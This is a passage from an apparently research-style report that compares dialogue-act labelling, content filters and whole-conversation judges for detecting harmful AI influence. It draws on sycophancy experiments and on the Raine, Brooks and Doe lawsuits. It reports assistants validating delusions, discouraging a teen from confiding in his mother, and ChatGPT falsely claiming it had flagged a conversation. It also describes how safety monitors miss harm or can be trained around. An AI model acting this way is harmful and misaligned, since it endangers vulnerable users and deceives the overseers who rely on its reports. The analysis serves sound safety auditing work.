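PUPPET has the same problem. Some of its assistants had benign aims, and the comparison with the detectors treats changes in belief in either direction alike. One belief statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. A participant who became 20 points more convinced of this would get the same score as one who became 20 points less convinced. A better measure would count only changes towards the harmful aim.

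People may also change their minds without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared how eight persuasive strategies affected attitudes and behaviour, such as signing a petition. One strategy based on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to act. Across strategies, the effects on attitudes and behaviour had a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Because there were only eight strategies, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.60 to 0.79. A close relationship is therefore still possible, but auditors have good reason to measure behaviour directly.

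PUPPET's participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, on topics the researchers had chosen to avoid serious risk. The ratings don't show whether anyone bought a subscription, stopped seeing friends or still held the new belief a week later.

Some people consider manipulation harmful even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish "process harm", which an assistant does by trying to bypass someone's reasoning, from "outcome harm", which depends on what happens to the person. On this view, labels for manipulative acts can be evidence of wrongdoing even if they don't predict outcomes. An auditor could report that an assistant invented deadlines in 9% of its replies, but would need other evidence to say that users lost money as a result.

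### How sycophantic replies change intentions

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* measured whether people still wanted to repair a damaged relationship, which is closer to harm. Its three preregistered experiments included 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, taken from Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Each participant was randomly assigned a version of the model instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

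Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic replies.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
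| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted their source more. They also said they were more likely to come back with similar questions (about 13% more likely in the live chat).

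Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An annotator who counted friendly phrases would therefore miss what mattered in these experiments, which was whether the reply endorsed what the user had done.

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so they could show that the replies caused the differences. They did not test whether an auditor could predict people's intentions by labelling ordinary conversations, but the live-chat results give a rough idea of how well a label could perform. A yes-or-no label that recorded without error which version each person had talked to would have a correlation of about 0.30 with feeling in the right and −0.13 with willingness to repair the relationship. A single label for a whole conversation can thus predict an outcome if it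 marks the right behaviour. The second figure also shows that a real effect on people's intentions can produce a correlation as small as the one for persuasiveness in PUPPET.

The comparison has no neutral assistant. The non-sycophantic version in the live chat was told to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may be because criticism made people more willing to apologise. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

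It is also unclear how many of the live chat participants were worse off, because nobody had established who was at fault in their conflicts, and someone who had been treated badly may be right not to apologise. The imagined disputes did have an outside verdict on who was at fault, but the participants had no real relationship to lose.

All three experiments measured what people intended or wrote during the study, not what they did afterwards. A researcher could ask participants a month after a similar live chat whether they had spoken to the other person in the conflict and whether they regretted how they had handled it. If annotators labelled the chats without seeing those answers, the researcher could look for patterns in half the conversations and test them on the other half. That would show, for instance, whether agreement just after a user expresses doubt predicts a lasting rift better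 than the total amount of agreement does.

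## Comparison with content filters and whole-conversation judgments

Companies such as OpenAI already run content filters on their assistants' conversations, so labelling dialogue acts is worth the extra work only if it finds harm that the filters miss. It also has to compete with the simpler method of having a language model judge a whole conversation directly.

### How content filters work

A content filter typically scores each message on several categories of forbidden subject matter. It flags the message if any score passes a threshold, and the company decides what happens next. ChatGPT's filter is a separate model from the one that writes the replies. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the filter reads the ongoing chat and can end it.

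A lawsuit over the death by suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025 describes such a filter. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's system scored all of his messages and images for categories including self-harm, violence and sexual content, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. A reviewer who read only messages scoring above 90% would have seen about 6% of those flagged.

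These categories describe what a message is about, not what it does. A reply urging a user to call a helpline and a reply urging him to keep his feelings secret could both score highly for self-harm. In the Raine case, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The complaint quotes replies that advised him against confiding in his mother. Both accounts could be accurate, and dialogue act labels could show how often each kind of reply occurred and in what order.

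Filters can also have a category for manipulation. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It labelled 12.88% of them manipulative, a category that included love-bombing, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Experts who reviewed about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that the category may be too broad. The classifier gave each post only its most severe label, so it would have marked a flattering scam "malicious" without recording the flattery.

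Filter makers revise their categories, so an auditor should check the current list before comparing a filter with dialogue act analysis. A filter with a category for flattery or false urgency already labels dialogue acts, one message at a time.

Checking single messages can miss problems that develop over a conversation. According to the Raine complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when the tests were conversations of several turns. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, and both sets of tests measured the assistant's replies rather than the filter. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions".

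### The Allan Brooks logs

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. His complaint, *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), says he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days.

Most of the replies it quotes are praise and reassurance. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said his brother thought he was manic, ChatGPT told him he had made a discovery and that his brother hadn't seen the whole process. A filter for violence, self-harm and sexual content would probably not flag such replies, although one with a category for hacking might have flagged the talk of breaking encryption.

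Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran classifiers on the logs. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*). According to Futurism, OpenAI had developed the classifiers with MIT and made them public.

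These classifiers label what a reply does, so they are closer to dialogue act labelling than to content filtering. Adler's results suggest that such labels can describe a harmful conversation, but don't suggest that they could distinguish Brooks from other users. Assistants validated users in most of Alnasser and colleagues' test replies and praised them in nearly all of the voice study's conversations, so a high rate of agreement is a weak warning sign on its own.

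The order of acts may be more distinctive. According to Brooks's complaint, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks, and it reassured him every time. Few people ask that often, so an auditor could search for those who do and check whether the assistant ever gave them a reason for doubt. The repeated question alone may identify most such users, so the auditor would have to test whether labelling the replies adds anything.

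Brooks eventually described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. A company could run a similar check by giving the user's main claim to a model that has not seen the conversation. This would provide a reference answer to compare with the assistant's replies, which agreement labels do not provide.

An auditor also can't rely on an assistant's account of its own filter. After Brooks stopped believing in the discovery, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it claimed to have triggered a moderation flag manually. OpenAI told Adler that ChatGPT could not do this, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. An auditor needs the company's moderation records to find out what a filter flagged.

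### Failures to detect and failures to act

A more accurate detector helps only if someone acts on its warnings. In the cases below, the problem was often how the company responded to warnings from its system or from a person.

| Case | What OpenAI's tools detected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Raine's messages | The filter flagged 377 for self-harm | OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, according to the complaint |
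| Raine's final photograph | The filter gave an image of his preparations a score of 0% for self-harm | There was no flag to act on |
| Jane Doe's former boyfriend | An automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it | A human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account, according to her complaint |
| Brooks's conversations | OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the constant validation | Their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", according to Adler |

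Of these, only the photograph is clearly a detection failure. Labelling dialogue acts in the text would not have corrected the image score, though it might have drawn attention to the surrounding conversation. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team about the harm he suffered. Nolan reports that the replies were largely generic or misdirected, including advice about personalisation settings.

The flag in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) concerned a different danger from the one Doe describes. She alleges that ChatGPT endorsed her former boyfriend's delusions, including a belief that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea, and wrote pseudo-clinical reports about her that he used to harass her. One report described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". A reviewer looking for evidence of weapons might have missed both behaviours. A record showing that the assistant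 kept endorsing his accusations against one woman would have been more useful to a reviewer who read it. Doe did not have the chat logs and based her account mainly on the reports and emails he had sent her.

The accounts from court filings are allegations, and the litigation is ongoing. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law filed three more lawsuits, which it expected to join a coordinated set of cases against OpenAI in San Francisco.

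### The argument for dialogue acts

The argument that dialogue acts would detect harm better than a content filter has five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Harmful influence often contains nothing forbidden | Examples such as Brooks's logs, but no estimate of how often this happens |
| It leaves a trace in dialogue acts | Praise, agreement and pressure are often visible; omissions and hidden aims may not be |
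| Annotators can label the trace | They agree well on apologies and poorly on many manipulative tactics |
| The labels predict harm | Acts helped to forecast hostility in online arguments, but manipulation detectors barely tracked belief change in PUPPET |
| They predict it better than a filter | None of the studies or cases described here tests this |

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) defend the first premise with an imagined case. Someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and avoids prohibited content, but over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens in every system, and add that repeated reassurance can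 also be useful support.

The Raine case, however, supports the use of content filters, because the conversations contained forbidden subject matter for months. If most seriously harmful conversations contain such material at some point, a filter could find them even though its categories don't describe what went wrong. An auditor would need to know how many harmful conversations never trigger a filter, which individual cases can't show.

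Research on delusional spirals supports the second premise. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes the typical sequence. A user presents a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model affirms it, encourages it or helps build on it, without the pushback a friend or therapist would give. An annotator could label each step, but someone would still have to check the idea itself, as with any label for agreement.

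### Judging the whole conversation

A judge that reads the whole transcript doesn't need a list of acts. It can consider what the assistant left out, what the user said earlier and how the conversation changed. The largest example is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant could disempower users by distorting their beliefs or leading them to judge or act against their own values.

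The table applies their three categories to the woman who quarrelled with her brother.

| Category | What the assistant might distort | In the quarrel with the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user's beliefs about the world | It confirms her false suspicion that he is stealing from their mother |
| Value judgment distortion | The user's moral judgments | It tells her that he is "toxic", and she adopts the verdict |
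| Action distortion | Decisions that depend on the user's values | It writes a message ending contact, and she sends it unchanged |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, which the researchers treated as a risk factor rather than a harm. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

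These ratings measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In some conversations users returned with regrets, including some who had sent messages the assistant drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". But without a separate measure of outcomes, the study can't show how often harm followed a severe rating.

It does show why user approval is a poor substitute for such a measure. Among conversations with user feedback, those judged to have moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. Training on approval can make the problem worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal "holding sycophancy in check".

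A whole-conversation verdict is harder to check than a set of act labels. If a judge rates a 200-message conversation "severe", a reviewer who doubts the rating may have to read all 200 messages, whereas an act label points to a particular reply. The judge could quote messages to support its verdict, but those might not be the ones that led to it. Judging the whole conversation also doesn't guarantee a useful prediction, since the PUPPET detectors that barely tracked belief change scored whole conversations too.

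Very long conversations are also hard to judge as a whole. Brooks's ran to more than a million words, and a judge that can't read that much at once has to work from excerpts or summaries, which may omit the exchange that matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* avoided this problem by using 56 test conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. The study found that ChatGPT behaved very differently in the ordinary chat interface than through the API, the connection that software uses. An auditor should therefore compare detection methods on transcripts from the interface people use.

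### Rare harms and false alarms

When harm is rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector has the 76% sensitivity and 88.2% specificity measured for single messages in Moore and colleagues' logs. It would wrongly flag 11.8% of harmless conversations.

correct share of flags = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

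= (0.76 × 0.001) / (0.76 × 0.001 + 0.118 × 0.999) = 0.0064

About one in 156 flags is correct. The next table shows how this fraction changes with specificity if the detector still finds 76% of harmful conversations.

| Specificity | Flags per 100,000 conversations | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 88.2% | 11,864 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1,075 | 7% |
| 99.9% | 176 | 43% |
| 99.99% | 86 | 88% |

Content filters and whole-conversation judges can both flag harmless conversations by mistake, but a method that checks every message has more chances to do so in a long conversation. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless 100-message conversations at least once. Requiring several flags, or a particular sequence of dialogue acts, would reduce these false alarms but could miss a single dangerous reply.

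Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of illness, which ChatGPT may not have caused, but they are seven times as common among users as among messages. A detector that looks for patterns across a user's messages therefore starts with a higher base rate than one that judges each message separately.

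A company could also check flagged conversations with a second detector. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about one in 25 of the conversations flagged by both would be harmful, but both would flag only 58% of harmful conversations. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. A filter and a set of act labels might share fewer mistakes because they detect different things, which is one reason to test them together.

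### Privacy, cost and training

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that lets researchers study summaries of groups of conversations instead of reading individual chats. Privacy restrictions limited their analysis to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next, as an audit of slow changes would have to do.

A company could store only the dialogue act labels for each user, which would reveal less than the text, but it would still need some of the text to check the labels. The labels could also be sensitive themselves, as would a record showing that someone expressed romantic interest every night for a month.

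The compute each method needs depends on how much text the model has to process. If an LLM annotator is given the three previous messages along with each new one, as Moore and colleagues' was, it processes most messages about four times. A judge that is given a finished conversation processes each message once. But if the company wants warnings during the conversation, a judge that starts again after every new message would process 5,050 messages over a 100-message conversation, compared with about 400 for the annotator. A small content filter that processes each message once would normally need less compute than either.

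Labels can also become less informative if a developer trains a model to avoid them. If a developer penalises replies labelled as praise, the model might stop calling business plans brilliant but still endorse bad ones in a neutral tone. The praise rate would fall, but users might be no better off. In the experiments on personal conflicts, a warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, while endorsing their actions did.

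Filters and whole-conversation judges are open to the same problem. An auditor can reduce it by keeping some labels and test conversations out of training, and by periodically checking that a lower score still means better outcomes for users. Such checks are worth doing because Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes favoured those with more potential to disempower the user.

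### A test on the same conversations

To find out which method detects harm best, researchers could recruit people who agree to share a month of conversations with their usual assistant. A month later, an interviewer who hasn't seen the transcripts would ask them about outcomes chosen in advance, such as ending a close relationship or spending a large sum and regretting it. The researchers would then apply each method to the same conversations.

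| Method | What it reads | Possible score for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Each message | Number of flags, highest score and change over time |
| Act patterns | Dialogue act labels in order | How often reassurance follows the user's doubts |
| Whole-conversation judge | Complete transcripts | Rated likelihood of harm |
| Combination | The other three scores | One score weighted to predict the outcome |

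A fair comparison between dialogue act labels and a content filter should use patterns over time for both. In the Raine case, for example, flagged messages reportedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If researchers counted acts over a month but judged the filter one message at a time, the act labels might perform better only because they were based on more information.

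Researchers should also include a simple prediction based on conversation length and a pre-study questionnaire, because a method might otherwise look successful just by identifying people who were already in trouble.

They would develop all the methods on half of the users and test them on the other half. They would set each method's cut-off so that all of them flagged the same share of unharmed users, perhaps 1%. Otherwise, a method could find more harmed users simply by flagging more people. They would then compare the share of harmed users each method found.

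The study would need many harmed users. Suppose the test half contains 100, of whom the act patterns find 45 and the filter finds 30. If 25 were found only by the act patterns and 10 only by the filter, the difference of 15 would have a margin of error of about 11. If one user in 1,000 is harmed, the test half alone would need 100,000 people.

Researchers could study a more common harm or recruit extra people who are at high risk. In the second case, they should recruit harmed and unharmed users in the same way. If the harmed users came from a support group and the others from WildChat, a method could score well by detecting where the conversations came from, as Suh and Chang's classifier did. They would also need a separate sample of ordinary users to estimate how many false alarms to expect in practice.

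The most useful comparison may be between the judge alone and the judge combined with act patterns. If adding act patterns doesn't help the judge find more harmed users at the same false-alarm rate, a company has little reason to pay for them as a detector. It might still use them to show a human reviewer which replies to read first.
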